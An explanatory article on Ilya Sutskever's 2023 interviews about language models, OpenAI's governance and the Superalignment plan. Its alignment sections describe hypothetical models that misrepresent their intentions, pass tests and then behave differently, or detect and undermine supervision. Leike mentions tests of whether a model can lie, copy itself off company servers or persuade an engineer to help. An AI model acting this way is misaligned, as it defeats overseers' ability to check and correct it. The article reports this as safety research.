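# Ilya Sutskever's public interviews in 2023, before the OpenAI board crisis

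## Sutskever's position and public appearances in 2023

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who in 2015 co-founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2023 he was its chief scientist and sat on its board of directors. Between March and October he gave roughly a dozen interviews and talks about language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. He explained how they work, what limits them and why future systems could be dangerous. On 17 November Sutskever and other board members voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. People then searched the interviews for Sutskever's reasons for the vote.

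Sutskever comes from Nizhny Novgorod in Russia, grew up mostly in Jerusalem and moved to Canada with his family at 16. According to U of T Magazine's *Heard It Through the AI*, the University of Toronto admitted him from Grade 11 because of his courses at the Open University of Israel, and he stayed for three degrees. At 17 he began working with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. These programs are made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and learn by adjusting the connections. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, won a major image recognition contest with AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom. Google bought Hinton's small company and hired Sutskever, and while working there he showed that neural networks could also translate between languages. In 2015 Altman invited him to a dinner in Palo Alto with Elon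 Musk and Greg Brockman, and two days later Sutskever emailed to say he wanted to be involved. Musk has since called recruiting him "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful", as Mollman (2023) reports in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*.

Sutskever explained the conviction behind his career in an interview with the podcaster Craig Smith, which HackerNoon printed. He reasoned that the brain is a neural network with slow neurons, yet it solves tasks such as vision quickly, so a large artificial network with enough data must succeed at them too. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that artificial neurons resemble biological ones. He acknowledged this in a talk for Stanford students, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), where he said that the two are similar "if you squint", and that researchers simply ran with the assumption.

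### Why a nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing, more than it could expect from donors, so it set up a company to take investors' money, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Brockman and Sutskever announced the arrangement in a post (OpenAI, 2019). Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Investors also signed agreements accepting that the company's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Sutskever told the Stanford students to think of OpenAI's equity as a bond, because the company's obligation ends once it has paid out.

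Directors at most companies represent investors, but OpenAI's had to represent "humanity", in the words of *Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, and answered only to themselves. By then the board had six members: the founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Adding or removing a member took a majority of four votes, so the three outsiders needed the vote of at least one founder, which Sutskever gave them in November.

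In May 2023 Altman described this structure to Congress as a safeguard that kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against a later restructuring, quotes his testimony at length. Some directors did have a financial interest, however. At Stanford, Sutskever said that Altman held no equity but that the other founders did, a group that includes him. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls.

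### The terms he used

Next-token prediction means training a model to guess the next word or word fragment in a text. After "The capital of France is", a trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. Sutskever told the Stanford students that this task is practical because it is hard to define what it means for a network to understand something, but easy to measure how far off its guesses are. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how to change the network's connections to reduce the error. Pre-training is the first stage of training, when a model learns next-token prediction from very large amounts of text, such as digitised books and much of the internet.

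A model that has only been pre-trained will readily continue a false statement with another one. A later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), corrects this. People judge the model's outputs, for instance by rating "I don't know" above an answer with an invented source. Their judgements train a reward function, a program that scores outputs, and the scores then shape the model's behaviour. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that once people have trained the reward function, the rest of the process is automatic.

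Scaling means improving models by using more computation, more data and larger networks. It produced much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. In April 2023, Sutskever told the Stanford audience that the easy part of scaling had ended. He said companies had made their first leaps by using data centres they already owned for a single training run, and the next leaps would have to wait for new data centres to be built. He still expected robust progress from many smaller improvements elsewhere.

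Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a program told to cut a firm's phone bill would be misaligned if it disconnected the phones, even though it followed the instruction.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual tasks a person can do. OpenAI's charter defines it more strictly, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sutskever told Patel that the term was ambiguous and that, by some readings, an average undergraduate would qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever signed, said that within ten years AI might conceivably do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It called for an international body to inspect such systems. It also described the risks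 of existing models as comparable to those of other internet technologies, so Sutskever's warnings about superintelligence are not evidence that he thought ChatGPT was dangerous.

### GPT-4 and the end of openness

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, which had by then passed 100 million users. The new model accepted images as well as text and scored well on a simulated bar exam. The 98-page technical report left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. Researchers complained that OpenAI, despite its name, had stopped publishing.

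Sutskever defended OpenAI's silence to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, which The Verge published the next day. He cited competition and safety, and said competition mattered more for now, but safety would matter more once it became easy to do great harm with the models. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he replied: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI was going to be as powerful as OpenAI believed, open-sourcing it for anyone to run and alter made no sense, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone "in a few years". He called training data a form of technology and said it should be guarded like the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its training data. He agreed with critics that everyone would learn more about the models if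 more people studied them. Fortune (2023) quoted his admission of error within two days.

He ranked the reasons the same way elsewhere. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, Kahn (2023) reports that he attributed the secrecy primarily to "a competitive environment". At Stanford, the host, Ravi Belani, asked whether safety or money had driven the decision, and Sutskever answered that the field was in its "competitive phase" and that safety would take over later. His example of a model too powerful to publish was one that could set up and run a biological laboratory by itself, hiring the technicians and doing the paperwork. OpenAI's secrecy in March is therefore not evidence that its chief scientist was alarmed by GPT-4. He defended the release to Kahn by asking, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" In his view, the safeguards, usage rules and monitoring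 were good enough to release it.

### Chronology and kinds of record

Sutskever "doesn't give a lot of interviews", wrote MIT Technology Review in a profile of which Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* gives an excerpt. Altman, by contrast, spent much of that summer speaking to full auditoriums around the world. These are Sutskever's main appearances and publications of the year before the board crisis:

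- Shortly before 14 March: Craig Smith interviews him for the podcast Eye on A.I. (edited transcript).
- 15 March: The Verge and Fortune publish his remarks on GPT-4 (quotations within news articles).
- 15 March: Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, records a conversation with him about how GPT-4 and its forerunners learn (video, with a company summary, NVIDIA's *AI Opener*).
- 27 March: Patel releases a podcast with him on models and the road to AGI (full transcript).
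- 26 April: Stanford publishes his talk with Belani (full transcript).
- 22 May: he signs the post on governing superintelligence with Altman and Brockman (company post).
- 5 June: he appears with Altman at Tel Aviv University (press report with quotations).
- 5 July: he and his colleague Jan Leike announce Superalignment, OpenAI's project and team for aligning superintelligence (company post).
- 17 July: an interview with Sven Strohband comes out, partly on the risks of superintelligence (video, with a partial amateur transcript).
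- September: TIME runs a short profile about his work on Superalignment (edited, a few quotations).
- 17 October: he gives a TED talk (prepared speech).
- 26 October: MIT Technology Review publishes its profile, on his turn towards superintelligence (edited, with the reporter's commentary).

The full transcripts are the best evidence of Sutskever's views because they preserve the questions and the hedges in his answers. When Patel asked how long AGI would take, Sutskever declined to give a number and explained why; a profile writer might have kept only the explanation. MIT Technology Review's reporter describes long pauses in which Sutskever considered a question like a puzzle, and the article gives the answers that followed. The company posts are weaker evidence of his own views because outsiders can't tell which signatory wrote or insisted on a given sentence. The May post also thanks Toner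 for her help, so four of the six people on the board in November had some part in it.

Two of the interviewers had business ties to OpenAI. Huang's company made the chips that ChatGPT ran on. Khosla Ventures' *What AI is Making Possible* lists the Strohband conversation as part of the investment firm's summits for chief executives. In 2019, OpenAI had named the firm as an investor. Neither setting was suited to hard questions about how OpenAI was run.

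The Strohband interview was also probably recorded before its release date, on about 23 May. In it, Sutskever mentions a letter that OpenAI had posted "yesterday" proposing an international organisation to set standards, which matches the company's post of 22 May. *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, which transcribes the interview, places the recording after the Superalignment announcement, but the May date would put it some six weeks before that announcement.

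### Craig Smith, Stanford and Tel Aviv

Smith complained that when he asked ChatGPT about himself, it listed awards he had never won. Such inventions are called hallucinations. Sutskever said that pre-training gives a model a great deal of knowledge about the world but leaves its outputs worse than they could be, and that RLHF works on the outputs. He hoped that improving RLHF would teach the model not to hallucinate. On whether it would really learn, he said "let's find out", but added that there was "quite a high chance" of the approach dealing with hallucinations "completely". He described a mechanism but gave no measurements. Kahn reports that, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said the model was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers, which was a real gain but far from eliminating hallucinations.

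He was more persuasive on whether a model can learn about the world from text alone. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models lack a non-linguistic model of the world. Sutskever responded with the example of colour. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. In a network trained only on text, the embedding for purple is closer to the one for blue than to the one for red, and the embedding for red is closer to the one for orange than to the one for purple. He said that a network would learn this faster with images, but that text is enough. The example shows that text carries some of the structure of the visible world, but not how much.

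At Stanford, Sutskever spoke more readily about what the models lacked. He said they had knowledge of far more subjects than any person, but a student could learn calculus from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises, while a network needed a vast number of books. For that reason he refused Belani's request to rate ChatGPT as a fraction of a human. He expected machines to learn faster than people at some point, but would not say when.

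Belani also asked Sutskever whether the ethics of OpenAI's choices was his concern. Sutskever said that although his job was mainly to advance the science, he felt "direct responsibility for what OpenAI does" as one of its founders. He wanted governments to set clear rules for training more powerful networks, with tests of what a system can do and forecasts of what it will be able to do when training ends. He avoided the phrase "slow down" and said progress should be "sensible", with the homework done at each step.

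In Tel Aviv, the moderator and the audience asked Sutskever and Altman about three risks: lost jobs, malicious use and an AI that escapes its makers' control. Gan-El, in *OpenAI's chief scientist*, quotes Sutskever as saying that the last would be "pretty bad" and that it would be "a big mistake" to build a superintelligence "that you don't know how to control". On misuse, he spoke of a future, far more advanced AI that could cure every disease or create one worse than any before. He expected a long period of economic uncertainty, with new jobs alongside the lost ones and a need for something to "soften the blow". Altman opposed heavy regulation for the time being and repeated the proposal for a global body to test and audit the most powerful models. The quotations show no disagreement between the two men, though one between a chief executive and one of his directors would be unlikely to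 surface on the chief executive's public tour.

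## March 2023: next-word prediction, scaling and reliability

Sutskever gave his fullest account of how language models work in his March 2023 interviews with Huang and Patel. Speech-recognition software produced both transcripts of the Huang talk, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023) and Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). They match on the most important passages, though Thompson's has errors such as "obstruct" for "abstract". NVIDIA's summary is less reliable to quote because it runs sentences together, so Sutskever seems to call what the network learns "a projection of the world". In both transcripts, he describes the text that way.

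### Prediction as understanding

Sutskever argued that text is a projection of the world, because people write about a world that exists outside their writing. To predict text, a network has to learn its statistical patterns, and to learn them very well, he told Huang, it has to learn something about the process that produced the text, including people's hopes, motivations and situations. A network that predicts text better therefore has a clearer internal picture of the world. He thought GPT-4's more accurate next-word prediction was perhaps the most important difference between it and the original ChatGPT.

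He described this kind of learning as compression. If a model gives the next word a probability of p, a suitable code can store that word in −log₂ p bits, so likelier words take less space. Pre-training reduces the total number of bits, so learning to predict text amounts to learning to compress it. Sutskever said this was one of OpenAI's two big early ideas, the other being reinforcement learning. He reasoned that anyone who compresses data well enough must extract "all the hidden secrets" in it.

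Sutskever's example was a detective novel. On the last page the detective announces the culprit's name, which the network has to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four suspects. A network that has understood nothing gives each a probability of 25%, so its loss on the right name is 2 bits. A network that has put the clues together and gives the right name 90% has a loss of about 0.15 bits. Training reduces loss, so it favours the second network, although nobody has programmed it to reason.

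Solving the crime barely improves a network's average score. In a novel of 100,000 words, the 1.85 bits saved on the name come to less than 0.00002 bits per word. A network can gain far more by getting grammar and common phrases right. It might also guess the murderer from the habits of the genre, such as by picking the least likely character. Prediction can reward understanding, but a better average score doesn't prove that a network has understood the plot.

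Sutskever had some good experimental evidence that prediction can produce useful internal concepts. Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single unit inside it that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although sentiment is a much simpler concept than guilt.

Sutskever accepted that text, like a shadow, loses information. He said people hear only about a billion words in their lives, so they depend heavily on sight, but a network can read trillions of words and make up for part of what it can't see. He called this "an exchange rate" between text and images, which fits the colour example he gave Smith.

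### Whether prediction can surpass people

Patel objected that a network that learns to predict what people write should at best match them. Sutskever disagreed. He argued that to predict people's words well, a network must work out what makes them behave as they do, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. It can then also predict how people with other combinations of characteristics would behave. If asked what someone with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, a good enough network could probably extrapolate an answer even if no such person exists. Following its answers would then give better-than-human performance.

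Patel asked where the network would get that insight. Sutskever replied that it would come "from the data of regular people". He added that the extrapolation would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

The argument does refute the simple claim that an imitator can never surpass the people it imitates. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, because the network has to deduce things the writer chose, such as who the murderer is in a novel. A network can also combine a chemist's knowledge with a patent lawyer's, even if nobody who wrote its training data has both.

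The argument is much weaker when extended to a person wiser than anyone in the data. Pre-training can't correct the network's guesses about such a person, because no such person has written anything. The network might only reproduce what ordinary writers imagine a genius would say. Knowing that a brilliant mathematician would find a proof is also very different from finding it. Sutskever acknowledges a limit when he says "not indefinitely", but he doesn't say how to locate it, so his argument shows that prediction might surpass people without showing that it would.

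Language models have since surpassed people at some tasks, but not through prediction alone. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model rewarded for correct solutions can discover methods that nobody has written down. The proof supports Sutskever's conclusion that language models can surpass people, but it isn't evidence that prediction alone would have been enough.

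They also went beyond what he expected of AI in research. He told Patel that a descendant of ChatGPT would suggest fruitful ideas to researchers, but according to the transcript, he did not think this would let them solve problems they couldn't solve before.

### What he expected from scaling

Sutskever told Huang that he had long had "a very strong belief that bigger is better". In NVIDIA's summary, he adds that a goal at OpenAI "was to scale". In both transcripts, he makes the more careful claim that the goal was to figure out how to use scale correctly.

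Patel asked Sutskever how seriously he took scaling laws as forecasts of reasoning ability. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computation used in training. Sutskever answered that they only forecast how well a model predicts the next word. He believed that this was linked to reasoning, but called the link "complicated" and said other methods might give "more reasoning per unit effort".

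One such method, having the model write out its reasoning, was already available. Sutskever said that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they had to do it silently, but "quite good" when they could think out loud. Asked for 17 × 24, for example, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the results to get 408. This helps because the network does a limited amount of computation for each word, and writing out the steps gives it more computation and a record of its results so far. He expected special training to improve this kind of reasoning a great deal.

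That forecast has held up very well. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were early models of this kind. In his second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever described how such training seems to work: the model takes thousands of steps or more to produce a solution, and the solution's grade serves as the training signal for every step. He had anticipated the general pattern at Stanford in April 2023, when he said that specialist training should eventually have "a huge impact", but only after general training had taught a network to understand the questions (Stanford eCorner, *The Future of Deep Learning*, 2023).

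He also expected companies to run out of data one day. Huang mentioned an estimate that the world had between 4 and 20 trillion useful tokens, the words and word fragments that models train on. Sutskever thought there was probably more data than people realised. He told Patel that the situation was "still quite good" but that companies would need other ways to improve models by the time the data ran out. Reinforcement learning became the main one. In 2025 he said, based on what people said on Twitter, that companies were using more computation for it than for pre-training.

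Sutskever told Patel that next-word prediction would go "really, really far", but that "this exact paradigm is not quite going to be the AGI form factor". He expected its successor to combine several existing ideas but declined to say which.

### Reliability as the main obstacle

Sutskever told Huang that reliability was "currently the single biggest obstacle" to the models being truly useful. He said they already had many of the necessary abilities but couldn't be trusted to use them correctly every time. He gave the example of a model that summarises a long document. The summary is useful, but the reader can't be sure that it includes every important point without reading the document.

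He made the same point to Patel with self-driving cars. A Tesla seemed able to do everything a driver does, yet it was still far from reliable enough, and language models might be in a similar position. Patel then asked what the reason would be if the models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this outcome unlikely, but said the reason would be poor reliability. People would still have to "double-check everything", which would limit the systems' value.

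Small error rates matter because they compound over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. So a model can look excellent in conversation and still fail at most long tasks. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected, so a model that checks its work can do better.

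Sutskever expected a lot of progress on reliability "in the next two years". Almost exactly two years later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking many actions, could not reliably handle "even relatively low-skill, computer-based work". They seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Sutskever was right that reliability was the obstacle, but he was too optimistic about how soon it would be overcome.

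Progress since then has been fast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the exact figure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of estimating the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

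A 50% success rate is still far from what Sutskever meant by reliability. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it reports no horizon for 99% success because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If errors occur at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of roughly two hours at 95% and 24 minutes at 99%. On that assumption, the best models of late 2026 could do a short programming task with little checking, but somebody would still have to check a day's work.

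### The November 2025 interview

By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and co-founded a research company, Safe Superintelligence. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that research was now back, "just with big computers". He said models with 100 times the scale would be different but wouldn't transform everything. His dates are approximate. In an earlier remark quoted in CFG's *No deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, he placed the age of scaling in the 2010s.

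This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because in 2023 he had already said that data would run out, that easy scaling was over and that AGI would probably need something more. He was also still interested in large computers. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports a deal his company made the following July.

His view of reliability had changed much more. In March 2023 he told Huang that "a little bit more research" along existing lines would perhaps be enough to make models more reliable. In 2025 he said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that much depended on understanding "reliable generalization", the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He softened this within days, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*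 (2025), clarifying on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. METR's figures a year later support the clarification better than the original remark, since they show no sign of progress petering out.

Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". He described a model that fixes a bug but introduces another, then fixes the new one by bringing back the old. He suspected that companies were designing reinforcement learning with the tests in mind. Because models "generalize dramatically worse than people", he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He thought another student, who also does very well but practises for only 100 hours, would probably have the better career.

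If he was right, his 2023 argument about the imaginary wise person is doubtful, because extrapolating to someone unlike anyone in the data is a very hard kind of generalisation.

Others have made a similar complaint about METR's tests. *How to game the METR plot* argues that many of the longer tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, skills that companies were training for, and that only 14 tasks fell in one important range of lengths. METR has since added longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Sutskever's diagnosis, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

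The best evidence on the gap between ability and economic value comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

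Demirer and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the human steps later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that extra code adds little until somebody has reviewed it and prepared it for release. This looks much like the double-checking that Sutskever warned about in 2023. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the delay is due to unreliable code, because they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Perfectly reliable code would shorten the review, but somebody would still have to decide what to release, and new apps would still have to find users.

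## March to October 2023: aligning systems smarter than people

Sutskever told Patel in March 2023 that researchers had "a pretty good set of ideas" about how to align models at their current level. He was worried about later models that would be smarter than people and "capable of misrepresenting their intentions". Ordinary errors tend to show up if developers test a model enough, but a model that recognised the tests could pass them all and behave differently afterwards. By the autumn he was working mainly on this problem.

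### Several checks in place of one definition

Patel asked whether alignment would ever have a mathematical definition. Sutskever thought it unlikely. He expected several definitions, each covering a different aspect of alignment. He wanted developers to combine evidence of how a model behaves in tests, how it behaves when someone tries hard to make it fail, and how it works inside. He said that every such method "reduces the probability of misalignment".

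Combining the methods helps more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three tests each miss 10% of misaligned models. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of misaligned models get past all three. But if all three measure only behaviour, a model that hides its aims could pass them all, and the second and third tests would add almost nothing. Looking inside the network therefore matters most for the danger Sutskever had in mind.

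He expected a small network that people understood well to eventually do this by studying a large one that they didn't. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a short program can instantly confirm the factors of a huge number, even if they took months to find. But that program has an exact criterion for a right answer, and nobody has one for a network's intentions. Sutskever called researchers' understanding of their models "still quite rudimentary" and said there was no guarantee that today's approaches would work on far more powerful ones.

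Sutskever didn't know how to recognise a solution either. When Patel asked what result should earn a billion-dollar prize for alignment, he said he had been thinking about that question but had no criterion yet. He suggested that the judges might wait five years and then reward whatever had turned out to matter. He also declined to say how sure a developer should be before releasing a model, except that more capable models call for more confidence. That rule is sensible but hard to apply without a way to measure alignment.

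### Strohband: reactors, owners and natural selection

Sutskever described the dangers more fully to Strohband. The transcriber notes in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* that he put more weight on people and AI working together than OpenAI's Superalignment documents did. But the interview probably predates those documents, because Sutskever mentions a letter proposing an international organisation, which matches the post of 22 May and not the Superalignment announcement. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* also calls the May post a letter. Strohband brings up Altman's testimony to Congress as well, which took place the week before that post, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*. So the difference in emphasis can't show that Sutskever was revising the new team's plan.

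He told Strohband that he saw three challenges. He compared alignment to nuclear safety, saying that a reactor must not melt down even in an earthquake or if someone drives a truck into it. The comparison conveys how high the standard should be but leaves out the danger he had described to Patel. Engineers know the physics of a reactor and can list the ways it might fail, and an earthquake is not a deliberate attempt to exploit its weaknesses.

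He wanted regulation to focus on this very high level of capability. He said GPT-4 might be a place to start looking, but it was "not really what is interesting". The international body in the May post, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would likewise oversee projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* (2023).

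His next concern was misuse. People have conflicting interests, he said, and if they control superintelligences, "who knows what's going to happen". He hoped that a superintelligence would understand reality better than people do and help to solve the problems it had created. This hope is hard to reconcile with simple obedience, because a system that does whatever its owner intends will also help an owner with bad intentions. A system that refuses is relying on its own values, which somebody has to get right first.

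The last challenge, natural selection, would remain even if people solved the other two. Sutskever pointed out that selection acts on ideas and organisations as well as organisms, so a good arrangement may not last. He didn't explain how this would happen, but a simple example shows how it could. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources. One grows by 6% a year, and the other by only 5% because it spends some of its resources on people's welfare. After a century the first group is about two and a half times the size of the second, even though neither has attacked anyone. Sutskever suggested that people might respond by becoming part AI, with something like the brain implants of Musk's company Neuralink, but he wasn't sure.

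### The Superalignment plan

On 5 July Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced their new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive within the decade, and that nobody had a way to control it. RLHF depends on people judging a model's output. People can tell whether a summary of a news story is accurate, but they might not spot a hidden flaw in a million lines of code written by a system much smarter than they are. If they missed it, they would reward work that only looked good, and training would produce more of it.

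The plan was to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. Aligning this first researcher would take three kinds of work:

- **Training.** AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also study how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise.
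- **Validation.** Automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the network.
- **Stress tests.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

Sutskever had outlined much of this to Patel in March. The stress tests added a way to measure whether the checks work. If researchers plant 50 misaligned models and their methods find 45, the detection rate is 90%. That rate may be too optimistic, though, because a model trained to misbehave could be easier to catch than one that became misaligned unintentionally.

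OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. *AISN #14*, a newsletter on AI safety, shortened this to 20% of the company's compute and called it the largest such commitment by any leading lab or government. But the promise didn't include computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of it. The new team would not necessarily get all of that amount, since Leike and Sutskever expected many teams to contribute.

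Their goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, by mid-2027. They were more cautious in the footnotes, where they wrote that they were very uncertain about the speed of progress and had chosen to aim for superintelligence rather than AGI because it was the harder target. They warned that other assumptions might fail, such as that models couldn't detect and undermine supervision during training. They counted the problem as solved only if they could convince the machine learning and safety communities that it was. This gave them a test for success, though those communities could be wrong. Sutskever had lacked such a test when Patel asked him about the prize.

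### Does the plan need an aligned AI to begin with?

Soon after the announcement, Filan put the obvious objection to Leike in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. A useful AI alignment researcher would have to be intelligent, creative, good at planning and expert in how AI systems go wrong, and that combination sounds dangerous. Filan asked whether there would be any problems left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could make it safe.

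Leike answered that a great deal would be left. People could still follow much of what a human-level system did, so aligning it should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. That human-level system would then work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, which would do the same for the next version. He expected the eventual solution to look very different from current methods and perhaps to include formal proofs.

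This answers the objection that the plan is circular, but it makes the plan depend on a long chain of handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten in a row have only about a 60% chance. The real odds would be better if each system caught its predecessor's mistakes, and worse if a system hid a flaw and passed it on.

OpenAI would need to know whether it could trust the first researcher. Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raised the possibility that an AI assistant would only pretend to share people's aims. Leike proposed to Filan that developers measure dangerous skills separately from useful ones. They could test how well a model lies, or whether it can copy itself out of the company's computers or persuade an engineer to do so. If models became good at alignment research before they acquired these dangerous skills, developers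 could use them safely for a period. Leike admitted that nobody knew which skills would come first and called it an empirical question.

He also argued that the system wouldn't need long-term goals. It could do small, well-defined jobs, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people could combine the results. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment requires some idea of the whole project, which was hard to reconcile with Leike's aim of automating 99% or even 99.9% of the work. Leike thought that describing the broader goal in the prompt would be enough, and that people could reward a suggestion for looking promising without waiting years to see how it turned out.

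The high percentages matter because if people still do 1% of the work themselves, automating the rest can make them at most 100 times as productive, however fast the machines are. The remaining tasks would probably be the hardest to hand over safely, such as deciding whether to trust a new model. Sutskever had suggested a similar split in March, telling Patel that people might do 1% of the work of teaching new models and that he didn't want AI to do all of it.

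Leike favoured training with feedback on each small step, but said it was "very unclear" whether this could compete with rewarding only the final result. The reasoning models that followed seem, from Sutskever's later account, to have learned largely from final results instead. Leike's partial answer was that an in-house researcher doesn't have to compete with anyone's products, so OpenAI could accept a less capable system in exchange for a safer one. But OpenAI would have to keep choosing the safer one while its commercial models got better at the same research.

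Others rejected the approach altogether, including Shapira in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), a machine translation of the MIT Technology Review interview, three prominent critics of the big technology companies made fun of the announcement on Twitter. Abeba Birhane, who worked on AI accountability at Mozilla, found it grandiose and empty. Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, shuddered at the thought of a ChatGPT even better aligned with OpenAI's own technologists. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, joked that her alignment was bigger than theirs.

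Gebru's joke has a serious point, because Leike and Sutskever wanted AI to "follow human intent" but didn't say whose. They left broader social concerns to separate work with experts from other fields. The plan was incomplete even by Sutskever's own account, since in May he had listed misuse as a challenge that would remain after alignment.

### Parents and children

In October, Sutskever told MIT Technology Review why he had changed focus. In Wallstreetcn's version, he says the problem is unsolved, too few core machine learning researchers like him are working on it, and he is doing so out of self-interest. Mollman quotes him as saying it was "obviously important" that no superintelligence should "go rogue", whoever builds it.

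Sutskever's example of superhuman insight was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In the second game, commentators took its 37th move for a mistake and later admired it. Sutskever asked the reporter to imagine such insight applied to everything. The example also shows why superhuman systems are harder to supervise. Experts misjudged the move, but the rules of Go still determined who had won. If a superintelligence proposed an economic policy that experts thought mistaken, they would have no such rules for deciding who was right.

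TIME reported in September that Sutskever saw babies as proof that a weaker being can get a much more capable one to look after it. He said that parents care deeply about their children, and asked, "How does this imprinting work?" He wanted future systems to feel towards people "the way we feel toward our babies". He described the same ideal to MIT Technology Review, and U of T Magazine reported his hope of building an AI that "loves humanity".

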